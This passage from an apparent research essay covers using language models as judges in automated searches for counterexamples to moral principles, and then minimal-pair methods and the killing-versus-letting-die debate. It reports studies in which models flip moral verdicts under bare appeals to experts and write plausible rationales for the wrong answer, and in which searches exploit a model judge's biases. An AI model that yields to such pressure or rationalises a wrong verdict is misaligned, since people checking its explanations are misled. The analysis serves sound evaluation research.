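In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the principle fails in 100. The judge catches 90 of these and wrongly rejects the principle in 495 others. Suppose the judge is a model, and people would make the same mistake in 198 of those 495 cases. Showing all 585 rejections to people then removes the other 297 mistakes, which raises the share of correct rejections from 15% to 31%. Asking more people won't raise it further, because most people also reject the principle in the remaining 198 cases.

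### Early evidence for stand-ins

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained on moral judgments collected from crowdworkers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi handled complicated situations better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 but inherited biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Delphi's developers recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

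In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, which had no special training for the task, to rate the morality of 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at r = .95, and the agreement held across age groups and genders. The result suggested that models could replace human participants in some structured studies, or at least help researchers try out scenarios. In a later study by Dillion's group, people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of either a representative sample of Americans or an expert ethicist.

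A correlation of .95 is impressive, but a search needs the right verdict on each case it keeps. When scenarios run from rudeness to grave harm, a judge can score well just by telling mild wrongs from severe ones. Suppose people's average ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, have a standard deviation of 2.5. Even the best linear prediction from the model's ratings will then typically miss by about

2.5 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.8 points.

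If the prediction for an act is −3, an error of that size is too small to change the verdict. If the prediction is −0.5, people's average will fall on the other side of zero about one time in four, assuming normally distributed errors. The cases that divide philosophers are more likely to lie near the middle of the scale than at its ends.

### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the 464 scenarios also resembled text the models had seen in training. They reworded 30 of them, changing only a few words in each but greatly altering the meaning. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

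Four models rated both versions: a mini version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments. People and models read the same instructions, which warned that some of the behavior might seem bizarre. The table gives average ratings for some of the scenarios.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4 mini |
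|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the beard off a local elder to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut during a marathon in order to win | Ran on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | … before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
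| Sets traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between .46 and .64 on the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4 mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur's extra training on human responses made almost no difference.

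With the original wording, the average ratings from people and GPT-4 mini were on the same side of zero for all 30 scenarios. With the new wording, they were on opposite sides for eight, though people's average was almost exactly zero in one of these. People were often torn about the reworded acts, with averages within half a point of zero for nine of them. GPT-4 mini's average was never closer to zero than 1.59, so discarding its verdicts near zero would have removed few of its mistakes.

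Such mistakes can make a search keep a false counterexample or miss a real one. Suppose the principle is that it's fine to shave a man who needs a shave. The model rejects the principle in the case of the elder, so the program keeps the case, and the first person to read it throws it out. Now suppose the principle is that it's good to help people get out of prison. Most people would see the campaign for the rightfully convicted as a counterexample, but the model approves of the campaign, so the program discards the case and nobody sees it. Having people check the kept cases would catch only the first mistake.

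Schröder and colleagues deliberately wrote the new versions to mislead a judge that goes by surface wording, and some are silly, such as one in which a person shuts an elevator door on an "elderly mosquito". They acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites. I expect the strongest current models to distinguish "shaving" from "shaming", but the study didn't include them.

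Schröder and colleagues also cite Iris van Rooij and colleagues, whose mathematical argument, simplified, is that no feasible amount of training on observed behavior can produce a model that responds as people do to every input. If so, even a much better model will respond differently from people in some cases, and a search that rewards its mistakes will tend to find those cases.

### A judge that tends to say no

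Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did on 13 pairs of short stories. They also found a yes–no bias, in which a model's moral decision could flip when the question was reworded so that the same choice required the opposite answer.

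Lee and colleagues built a larger test for models only, with 218 scenarios. In one, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In the action version, he will kill the deer only if you tell him to, and the question is whether you will. In the omission version, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes and then no, and someone who wants it to live should answer no and then yes. A judge who says no both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other.

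The table shows how often each model answered the two versions in each way.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
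| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

If one of the two outcomes is right, this inconsistency sets a minimum error rate, as framing effects do. GPT-4o, the most consistent of the 13 models, would then be wrong in at least 7% of its verdicts on these scenarios, and Gemma 3 12B in at least 28%.

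These figures rest on the assumption that the judge should care only about the outcome. Someone who thinks we shouldn't interfere with nature or with our friends' choices would consistently answer no to both. Also, "no" always means doing nothing in this test, so the results can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no. The distinction hardly matters for a search, because a program can exploit either.

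In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model answered "no" to both versions less often. That is a reason to expect less of the problem in newer models, but the decline is far from uniform, since GPT-4o did better than the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When the researchers asked the first eight models they tested to reason step by step, the average rate of saying no twice fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of saying yes twice rose from 6% to 14%. When they asked the models to imagine the reversed situation before answering, the rate of saying no twice rose to 57%.

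### Endorsements and motives

A case can also contain other people's opinions. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how easily such opinions sway nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Llama 3, two of Qwen3 and one from Mistral. Each model answered a two-option question, then answered it again with an added claim, given without reasons, that experts or most people favored one of the options. Kim and Flanigan called the claim helpful if it favored the benchmark's answer and misleading if it favored the other option.

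On factual questions, strongly worded claims corrected 40% of the models' wrong answers and overturned 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell good advice from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

I doubt the experiment shows this. Before any claim was added, the models chose the benchmark's answer to the moral questions 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, a "helpful" claim and a "misleading" one are both claims that the model's first answer was wrong, and we should expect them to work equally well. The experiment does show that a bare appeal to experts or a majority can reverse a large share of moral answers. The share ranged from about 10–15% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to more than 60% for GPT-4o mini.

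Having language models reason step by step raised the rate at which misleading claims overturned benchmark answers on moral questions from 37% to 51%. Kim and Flanigan read 500 of the explanations that models wrote before giving in to a misleading claim. In 82% of those on moral questions, the reasoning included the claim. Someone who reads a model's explanation to check its verdict may therefore find a tidy argument for the wrong answer.

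Models can also reach the same verdicts as people while describing the characters in a case quite differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a German doctor who learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatments he never gave. The doctor either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people.

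The models' average character ratings correlated with people's across the four versions, at .75 to .95. Every model rated whistleblowers as wanting to help others more than a doctor who kept quiet, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The smaller group of people saw no difference on this measure, but they rated the whistleblowers as 0.66 points more hostile towards the colleague, which the models mostly did not. People gave hostile doctors lower character ratings, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

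A model that agrees with people about an ordinary whistleblower may disagree with them when a program varies the case to make him spiteful. Wu and Dreher used only one story, did not preregister their analysis and asked about character, so they can't say how often this would happen with verdicts about right and wrong. Their results do confirm that a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement on particular cases. Llama 3.1 8B's character ratings correlated with people's at .92, yet it gave the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost identical scores (4.09 and 4.08).

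Of these experiments, only Lee and colleagues' included a model as recent as Grok 4.3. None tested the flagship models released in the summer and autumn of 2026, so the exact error rates may already be out of date.

### How a search exploits a model judge

A program that learns from its rejections can exploit these weaknesses without any information about them. Suppose the judge tends to answer no, and the principle is that we should end an animal's hopeless suffering when we can do so without sacrificing anything. If the friend is waiting for your word to kill the deer, the principle implies that you should give it. The judge answers no, so the program keeps the case. If the friend is already about to kill the deer, the principle implies that you shouldn't stop him. The judge agrees, so the program discards the case. After a few rounds, the program will mostly write cases in which the principle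 requires someone to step in.

The program could do the same to the opposite principle, that we should never let an animal be killed if we can prevent it without any sacrifice, by collecting cases in which a friend is about to act. The judge would then reject both principles, as majorities did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Gemma 3 12B answered no to both versions in more than half of the 218 scenarios, so a program could usually get both rejections from it.

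Researchers could prevent this by fixing the form of the question, but the program could still vary many details of the story. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in clear-cut scenarios. A program could also mention that a hospital's ethics board condemned the act, or describe something harmless in words that usually describe a wrong.

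A model's mistakes are also easier to collect than people's, because a program can try far more cases and have the same model judge them all, whereas a second person reading a case often doesn't repeat the first person's mistake. Wu and Dreher make the related point that asking one model 200 times in a simulated survey gives repeated samples from one system, not answers from 200 respondents.

Showing the kept cases to a model from another company helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by optimizing cases against one model, then comparing other models' verdicts on the winning cases with people's verdicts. None of the experiments described here did that, but two of them suggest that other models would make many of the same mistakes.

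In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, the two OpenAI models' ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated with those of Llama and Centaur at .71 to .84, while no model's ratings correlated with people's at more than .64. A panel of these four models would therefore often have agreed on ratings that differed from people's.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to help choose their 218 scenarios. They had it answer each candidate as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept those on which some of the answers favored opposite outcomes. All 13 models in the table, from eight developers, answered no to both versions more often in these scenarios than in a sample of the rejected ones. So one model's answers were enough to pick out cases where the others went wrong more often. The scenarios may be hard for people too, but we can't tell without human answers.

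The models' errors don't overlap completely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mini changed their ratings on different scenarios, and the Qwen and Llama reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiments had different weaknesses. A second model will remove some spurious rejections, but fewer than if its errors were independent of the first's. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), warns of the same problem in AI training, where feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. The models that write, solve and grade tasks may adapt to one another without improving by any outside standard.

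### Dividing the work between models and people

Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists shouldn't use models as participants, though models may help with brainstorming and pilot studies. They also cite Harding and colleagues' objection that researchers who must check a model's answers against people's might as well have asked people in the first place. The objection is weaker when searching for counterexamples, because people only have to check the cases the model selected. In the example, reading the 585 rejections takes one person about ten hours, compared with 170 hours for all 10,000 cases.

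Models seem well suited to proposing cases. Zhu and Lazar used a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should consider. Other researchers had graded models' essays against these lists, and even the best models did poorly. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89%, 88% and 84% of what the philosophers had listed. In a comparison with 11 models, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 appeared only in the philosophers'.

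The test may have been lenient, since another language model decided what counted as covered and even a tiny model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 81%. Many of the extra points were also about how to present an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Still, each relevant consideration listed is a feature that a program could add to a case or remove. Zhu and Lazar concede that a model can do well on this task and still be swayed by irrelevant framing, which is a good reason to use models to write cases but not to make the final judgment about them.

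Models can also screen out weak candidates. In the Counterexample Game, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did, but people seldom accepted one it had rejected, so a model that lenient is a reasonable filter. Some models will reject genuine counterexamples, as GPT-4 mini did with the convicted prisoners, so people should read a random sample of the discarded cases as well as the kept ones.

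People then decide whether each remaining case counts against the principle. How much researchers can trust the model's verdicts without this step depends on how often people disagree with them, and the choice of cases used to measure disagreement matters a great deal.

In the example, suppose that people reject the principle in all 100 cases where it fails and in the 198 where they share the model's mistake. The model and the people then disagree in 307 of the 10,000 cases, made up of 297 where only the model is mistaken and ten genuine counterexamples that it misses. A researcher who checked the model on randomly chosen cases would find about 97% agreement. But among the 585 cases that the model selected as counterexamples, people disagree with it in 297, or 51%.

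Lee and colleagues' results show a similar difference after much weaker selection. The researchers selected scenarios for disagreement among simulated philosophers. Their first eight models answered no to both versions in about 12% of the scenarios left out and 30% of those selected. For the other five models, the rates were 6% and 17%. A program that directly rewards the judge's mistakes would probably widen the gap.

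A person can judge a sample of 100 selected cases in less than two hours, which is enough to estimate the rate of disagreement with the model to within about ten percentage points. Researchers would have to repeat the check as the search goes on, because by the fifth round the program has learned which cases the model rejects, and the rate measured in the first round is a poor guide to the current one.

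Feeding people's verdicts back to the program, so that it stops writing cases that only the model rejects, would reduce the disagreement between people and the model. But the program would still be rewarded for cases that both wrongly reject, and it would write more of them. People and the model could end up agreeing about nearly every case on the list while the share of genuine counterexamples fell.

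## Minimal pairs for finding which feature drives a verdict

Collecting more verdicts on the same case shows how many people reject a principle there. To find out what in the case makes them reject it, we have to change the case. A minimal pair is two cases that differ in only one feature. If judges reject the principle in one and accept it in the other, that feature is responsible, and we can then ask whether it ought to matter. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments on distance succeeded because they separated distance from the features that usually come with it.

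Minimal pairs take their method from controlled experiments in science. Schickore, in *Controlled Experiments*, treats control of background factors as the fundamental issue in experimentation. A biologist who gives a drug to one group of mice has to keep the other group's food, cages and light the same, or she can't say what the drug did. Someone writing a minimal pair has to keep everything a reader might take into account the same, except the feature being tested.

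### Smith, Jones and the bathtub

In December 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed patients and their families to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked the doctrine behind this statement, that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. He thought it could cause needless pain, because a man with incurable throat cancer who will die within days may suffer longer if his doctor withholds treatment than if she gives him a lethal injection.

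Many people accept the doctrine because they think killing is worse in itself than letting die. Rachels tests this with two cases that he intends to be alike in every other respect.

Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones will also inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies, and he sneaks into the bathroom with the same plan. As he enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under. He doesn't need to, because the child drowns while he watches.

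Rachels thinks that Jones behaves no better than Smith. If letting someone die were less bad in itself than killing, Jones could partly defend himself by saying that he only let the child die, but Rachels thinks this is no defense. He concludes that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, so a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons.

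Rachels also explains why people think killing is in itself worse than letting die. Most killings we hear about are murders, while most stories about letting someone die involve doctors acting out of kindness, so we mistake a difference in motive for a difference between killing and letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* adds that it is usually, but not always, easier to avoid killing people than to save them. Throwing a life preserver is easy, whereas a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to keep his car from rolling into a pedestrian. Smith and Jones have the same motive and intention, and either could have spared the child with little effort.

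### Taking a case apart

Rachels knew which feature he wanted to test before he wrote his cases. A search instead returns a finished case with many features, any of which might explain why people reject the principle's verdict. Suppose the principle is again that people should return borrowed things when the owner asks, and the search returns this case. Karl lent Tom a hunting rifle. At midnight Karl turns up at Tom's door, shouting and bleeding from the lip, and demands the rifle back so that he can "finish things" with his brother. Of the readers, 80% say that Tom shouldn't hand it over.

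To find out why, researchers could do the following.

1. List the features: the threat to the brother, the blood, the shouting, the late hour, and so on.
2. Write a version of the case without each feature, replacing it with something neutral of about the same length. Karl could have a coffee stain on his shirt instead of blood on his lip.
3. Assign new judges at random to groups, and give each group one version. One group should read the original.
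4. Subtract each version's share of rejections from the original's. The difference is the feature's effect in this case.

The original needs fresh verdicts because the search kept it for its high score, and some of that score was probably luck. If researchers compared the old 80% with new verdicts on the altered versions, almost any change would seem to reduce the rejections. Using separate groups prevents order effects, but people who read only one version may give no weight to a feature they would consider relevant if they could compare two, as in the canal experiment.

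Testing two features together takes four versions, which psychologists call a 2×2 design. The table gives invented shares of judges who say that Tom should keep the rifle. The vivid telling includes the blood and shouting that the plain one leaves out. The three right-hand columns show possible results of the experiment, all consistent with the original 80%.

| Threat to the brother | Telling | Threat drives the verdict | Telling drives the verdict | Verdict needs both |
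|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Plain | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No | Vivid | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| Yes | Plain | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Yes | Vivid | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A feature's main effect is the average difference it makes across the versions of the other feature. When the threat drives the verdict, it adds 65 points in both the plain telling (from 10% to 75%) and the vivid one, so its main effect is 65 points, while the telling's is 5. The rejection then rests on something most people would call relevant, and the principle needs an exception. When the telling drives the verdict, the main effects are reversed. The rejection is then spurious, because Karl's bloody lip changes the verdict as much as his plan to shoot someone does in the first case.

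An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature depends on the other. When both features must be present to produce the verdict, the threat adds only 10 points in the plain telling but 65 in the vivid one, an interaction of 55 points. The threat's main effect is the average of the two, 37.5 points, which is far from its effect in either telling. The interaction could arise because readers of the plain telling missed how dangerous Karl was, or because the vivid telling made an idle threat look serious. To tell these apart, researchers could add a plain version that states outright that Karl will shoot his brother if he gets the rifle. If the share rises to about 75%, the first plain telling probably didn't make the danger clear.

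Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With 100 judges per version, a main effect has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points and an interaction has one of up to 10, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many judges. The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose the threat raises the share of rejections from 50% to 70% in one telling and from 80% to 95% in another. Its effect is smaller in the second telling in percentage points (15 instead of 20) but larger in odds, because the threat multiplies the odds of a rejection by 4.75 instead of 2.3. Researchers often analyze yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which works with odds. The statistics blog Data Colada warns that the sign of an interaction in such a model need not match the sign of its effect on the percentages.

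Removing one feature at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose Karl has threatened his brother and also stole the rifle from a neighbor, and either fact alone would lead 80% of people to say that Tom should keep it. If researchers remove only the threat or only the theft, the share stays at 80%, so neither seems to matter, although removing both would bring the share down to 10%.

It is better to vary all the features at once than to remove them one at a time. Six features make 64 combinations, and a program can write a randomly chosen one for each judge. With 640 judges, about 320 will read a version with the threat and 320 a version without it, and the same is true of every other feature. Each average effect then has a standard error of about 4 points. Dividing the same judges into seven groups, one for the original and one for each removed feature, would give a standard error of about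 7 points and would miss the case of the stolen rifle.

### Dilemmas from a template

A program can write cases in matched sets from the start, instead of taking them apart afterwards. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, using a causal template, a diagram of what causes what in a story. In the template, an action produces something good and something harmful, and another cause may also produce the harm. GPT-4 filled in the details, and a program combined the pieces into sentences.

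In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will deprive residents of a place they love for a while. The program can change three things:

- Losing the park is either a means to the improvements or a side effect of them.
- The loss is either evitable, because it won't happen unless Noor renovates, or inevitable, because a city mandate for construction will close the park anyway.
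- Noor either acts, by renovating the park, or omits to act, by not preventing a colleague from renovating it.

Each of the 50 scenarios has eight versions, for 400 in total. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately and checked that stage themselves.

The earlier *Off The Rails* (Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, 2023) let the severity of the harm vary from item to item. In one item, a character demolishes a historical building to make room for a hospital. In another, a character orders the killing of a child to win approval for a military mission. Two of the researchers checked the items and judged that about 90% had the intended structure, but the expected effects on permissibility did not appear. Instead, the severity of the harm predicted people's answers. The harms in the means versions were not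 well matched with those in the side-effect versions, so the pairs were not minimal even when their structure was correct.

For the 2024 study, the researchers had GPT-4 match mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones. When 80 people rated the results, there was no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions in how bad the harm was or how good the benefit was. Then 100 people read versions of ten scenarios with mild harms and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the act was morally permissible and that the character had intended the bad outcome. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

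| Feature | Permissible | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a means, compared with a side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| The harm is evitable, compared with inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| The character acts, compared with omitting to act | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Means and evitability had the effects that earlier research predicts, but the effects were small. The researchers also expected people to judge acting more harshly than omitting. They report no credible effect, but the estimate for permissibility is slightly in the opposite direction, and its interval excludes zero. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long superseded, showed the same broad pattern, and their ratings of the items correlated with people's ratings at .44 to .58.

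Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers added assumptions. They may suppose that if Noor didn't renovate the park, somebody else would, which makes the evitable harm seem closer to inevitable. The versions also differ in more ways than the researchers intended, even though the template changes the same sentence in every scenario. When Noor omits to act, preventing the project would mean interfering in a colleague's work, which many people would hesitate to do. A city mandate makes the harm inevitable but may also make the renovation look officially approved, and that might account for part of the 0.24.

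### When a feature matters only in some settings

Even if a pair is truly minimal and people's verdicts on it are correct, it may not tell us much about other cases. To get from his bathroom cases to hospital cases, Rachels needs the further premise that if killing is no worse than letting die in one pair, it is no worse in any. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejects arguments of this form, which he calls contrast arguments. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains that on Kagan's view they depend on the unstated assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If killing always added the same amount of badness, we would notice it in Smith's case, but the amount may depend on the other features of the case.

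Brown uses an example that the philosopher Graham Oddie took from Kant, who thought that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a virtuous person's life is worth 4 if he is unhappy and 10 if he is happy, while a vicious person's is worth −2 if he is unhappy and −6 if he is happy. Happiness adds 6 to the virtuous life and takes 4 from the vicious one, so happiness and virtue interact in the 2×2 design. Someone who compared only the two virtuous people would miss this and conclude that happiness is always good.

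Brown also shows that the simplest version of the additive assumption is absurd. It holds that for any two propositions X and Y,

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y),

where v is value. Let Y be the same proposition as X. Since "X and X" is just X, it follows that v(X) = 2v(X), so v(X) = 0, and nothing has any value. The formula goes wrong because it counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected version adds only parts that don't overlap, and it is compatible with Kant's view of happiness. It also places almost no limits on how we rank whole situations, so a defender of Rachels can't use it to get from the bathroom to the hospital.

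Thomson made a related objection in "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem" (1976). Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also wants his wife dead, and when she puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee by mistake, he withholds the antidote. Bert seems as bad as Alfred. But suppose that Alfrieda kills a man by cutting off his head, while Bertha kills one by punching him in the nose, knowing that a rare condition will make the punch fatal. Bertha seems as bad as Alfrieda, yet nobody concludes that cutting off someone's head is no worse than punching him in the nose. Making both acts fatal removes what normally makes beheading worse.

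Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. That I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but Dancy says it no longer is if I discover that you stole the book from a library. Holism can make sense of apparent contradictions. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls inequality a bad feature of a population but adds that it doesn't make the outcome worse when it comes about merely because extra people exist whose lives are worth living. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses how to read Parfit without supposing that he contradicts himself. If Parfit is right, people could correctly judge that inequality matters in a minimal pair with a fixed population and that it doesn't in a pair that adds people. Asscher (2008), in *The Moral Distinction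 Between Killing and Letting Die in Medical Cases*, similarly argues that the distinction matters in some medical cases and not in others.

Defenders of Rachels can narrow their claim. Perrett (1996), in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*, holds only that there is no *intrinsic* moral difference between killing and letting die, none that depends solely on the distinction between an act and an omission. If something else in the hospital makes killing worse, he can attribute the difference to that. The narrower claim is easier to defend but gives a doctor less guidance.

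The additive fallacy is less of a problem when researchers use pairs to examine a counterexample that a search has already found. They can learn why people rejected the principle about borrowing in Karl's case by comparing altered versions of that case, without assuming anything about other cases. Likewise, a single sound pair would refute the claim that killing is always worse than letting die, other things being equal. The fallacy becomes a danger when someone repairs the borrowing principle by adding "unless the owner has made a threat", because the exception will also apply in settings where a threat may matter less, or not at all. Each new exception therefore needs testing in several different stories.

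### Opposite verdicts on killing and letting die

In 2018, Scott Hill published a rival to Rachels's pair. As in Rachels's story, a man plans to murder his young cousin and finds the child already drowning by accident. In one case he watches the child drown, while in the other he insists on killing the child himself, in Hill's original version by slitting his throat. Hill finds the second man's act worse, which suggests that killing is worse than letting die.

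We can check the two pairs against each other. Rachels says Smith, who drowns a healthy child, acts no worse than Jones, who watches one drown. Hill says the man who insists on killing a drowning child acts worse than Jones. If both are right, that man also acts worse than Smith, even though his victim was about to die and Smith's was not. A holist might accept this odd result, but Hill thinks at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken.

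Zak Kopeikin replied that Hill's pair contains misleading differences, since one case is more violent and the man in it has a nastier preference. In Kopeikin's pair, each man finds his cousin unconscious in the water and doesn't care whether he kills the child or lets the child die, so he flips a coin. One gets heads and gently holds the child under, while the other gets tails and stands by, ready to do the same. The two men seem equally bad, and Hill shares that intuition.

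Each side therefore needs an error theory, an explanation of why people have the other side's intuition even though it is mistaken. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill distinguishes error theories that give an independent reason to distrust an intuition from "just so" stories, which only describe how it could be wrong. For example, if I were dreaming, that would explain why I seem to see my hand, but the mere possibility that I am dreaming gives me no reason to doubt that the hand is there.

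Hill's own error theory concerns moral luck, which is luck that seems to affect how wrongly someone has acted. Thomas Nagel described two drunk drivers who mount the same curb in the same way, but one of them kills a family who happened to be on the sidewalk. That driver seems to have done something worse, until we dwell on the fact that only luck separates him from the other. Hill concludes that acts seem more alike as luck becomes more salient. He adds that consequentialists, who tend to like Rachels's argument, should agree that this is a distortion, because they think the drivers' acts do differ in their results. The coin toss in Kopeikin's pair makes luck as salient as it can be, so we can't use the pair to determine whether killing is worse than letting die, because the two would seem equally wrong either way.

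Rachels suggested that we think killing is worse than letting die because most of the killings we hear about in the news are horrible, and Kopeikin develops this into an error theory. Hill replies that journalists may report killings because people already think killing is much worse, and he considers the explanation a just-so story for now.

Hill's argument about the coin is strong only if luck hides nearly the whole difference. With the drunk drivers it often doesn't, and Hill concedes that some people still see a difference after dwelling on the luck. The comparison is also loose, because luck gave the drivers different results, whereas a child dies in both of Kopeikin's cases.

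Hill removes the violence from his own pair by replacing the drowning with gas. A man is about to release a gentle but deadly gas when he notices that an accidental leak will kill his cousin anyway. In one version he leaves the leak alone, and in the other he repairs it and then releases his own gas. Hill still thinks the second man's act is at least a bit worse. An obvious objection is that this man seems more eager to do the killing himself. Hill answers that the eagerness can be worse only if killing is worse than letting die, just as a murderer who insists on wearing a green shirt instead of a red one does nothing worse. But some preferences reveal spite even when the thing preferred makes no moral difference. Dying on one's birthday is no worse than dying the day after, yet a murderer who waited for the birthday would strike many people as crueler. Some of the difference Hill sees between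 the two acts may likewise come from what the second man's eagerness reveals about him.

Hill also offers a pair in which both people only press buttons. One spends $3,400 over four years on things like video games, fancy beer, dental work and books for her children, when the money could have saved a child's life. The other gets the same things for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill finds the first permissible and the second impermissible. The pair avoids violence and luck, but the first case is very close to Unger's Envelope, so anyone who distrusts the lenient verdict there has no reason to trust it in Hill's case.

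The dispute also raises the question of whether a perfectly minimal pair is possible, since killing and letting die may always come with some difference in the killer's character. Hill suggests two looser definitions. The first requires the cases to be as similar as they can be, given that one involves killing and the other letting die. The second also allows further differences that result from the difference between killing and letting die. Under these definitions, however, a defender of either side can argue that an awkward difference belongs to the feature being tested. Hill does this when he treats the killer's worse preference as a consequence of killing's being worse, which is what his pair was supposed to establish.

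Minimal pairs can test the error theories themselves, because these theories make predictions about cases on which both sides agree. Another pair about killing would only add one more disputed verdict. According to Hill's error theory, a salient coin makes different acts look alike. A test could have a coin decide whether a man wins $100 from his neighbor in a fair bet or steals it from him. The neighbor loses the same amount either way, but nearly everyone thinks stealing is worse. If Hill is right, people should rate the two acts almost the same. If they still rate the theft as much worse, the coin does little to hide moral differences, and the equal verdicts in Kopeikin's pair are evidence that killing is no worse than letting die.

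Testing the suspicion about Hill's pair requires the opposite kind of control, with two ways of killing that everyone considers equally bad. If people condemn the murderer more when he insists on one of them, insisting by itself makes the killing seem worse, and researchers can estimate how much of Hill's gap it explains. Each of these experiments would need a few hundred verdicts. They might reveal a bias in both pairs, in which case neither intuition is good evidence about killing and letting die.

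## How to tell a mistaken rejection from a genuine refutation

Suppose a minimal pair shows that readers object to returning Karl's rifle because his lip is bloody. They seem to have made a mistake, but to say so we need some idea of what counts as a mistake about right and wrong. Philosophers disagree about this, and what a test can detect depends on which view we take.

### What counts as a mistake

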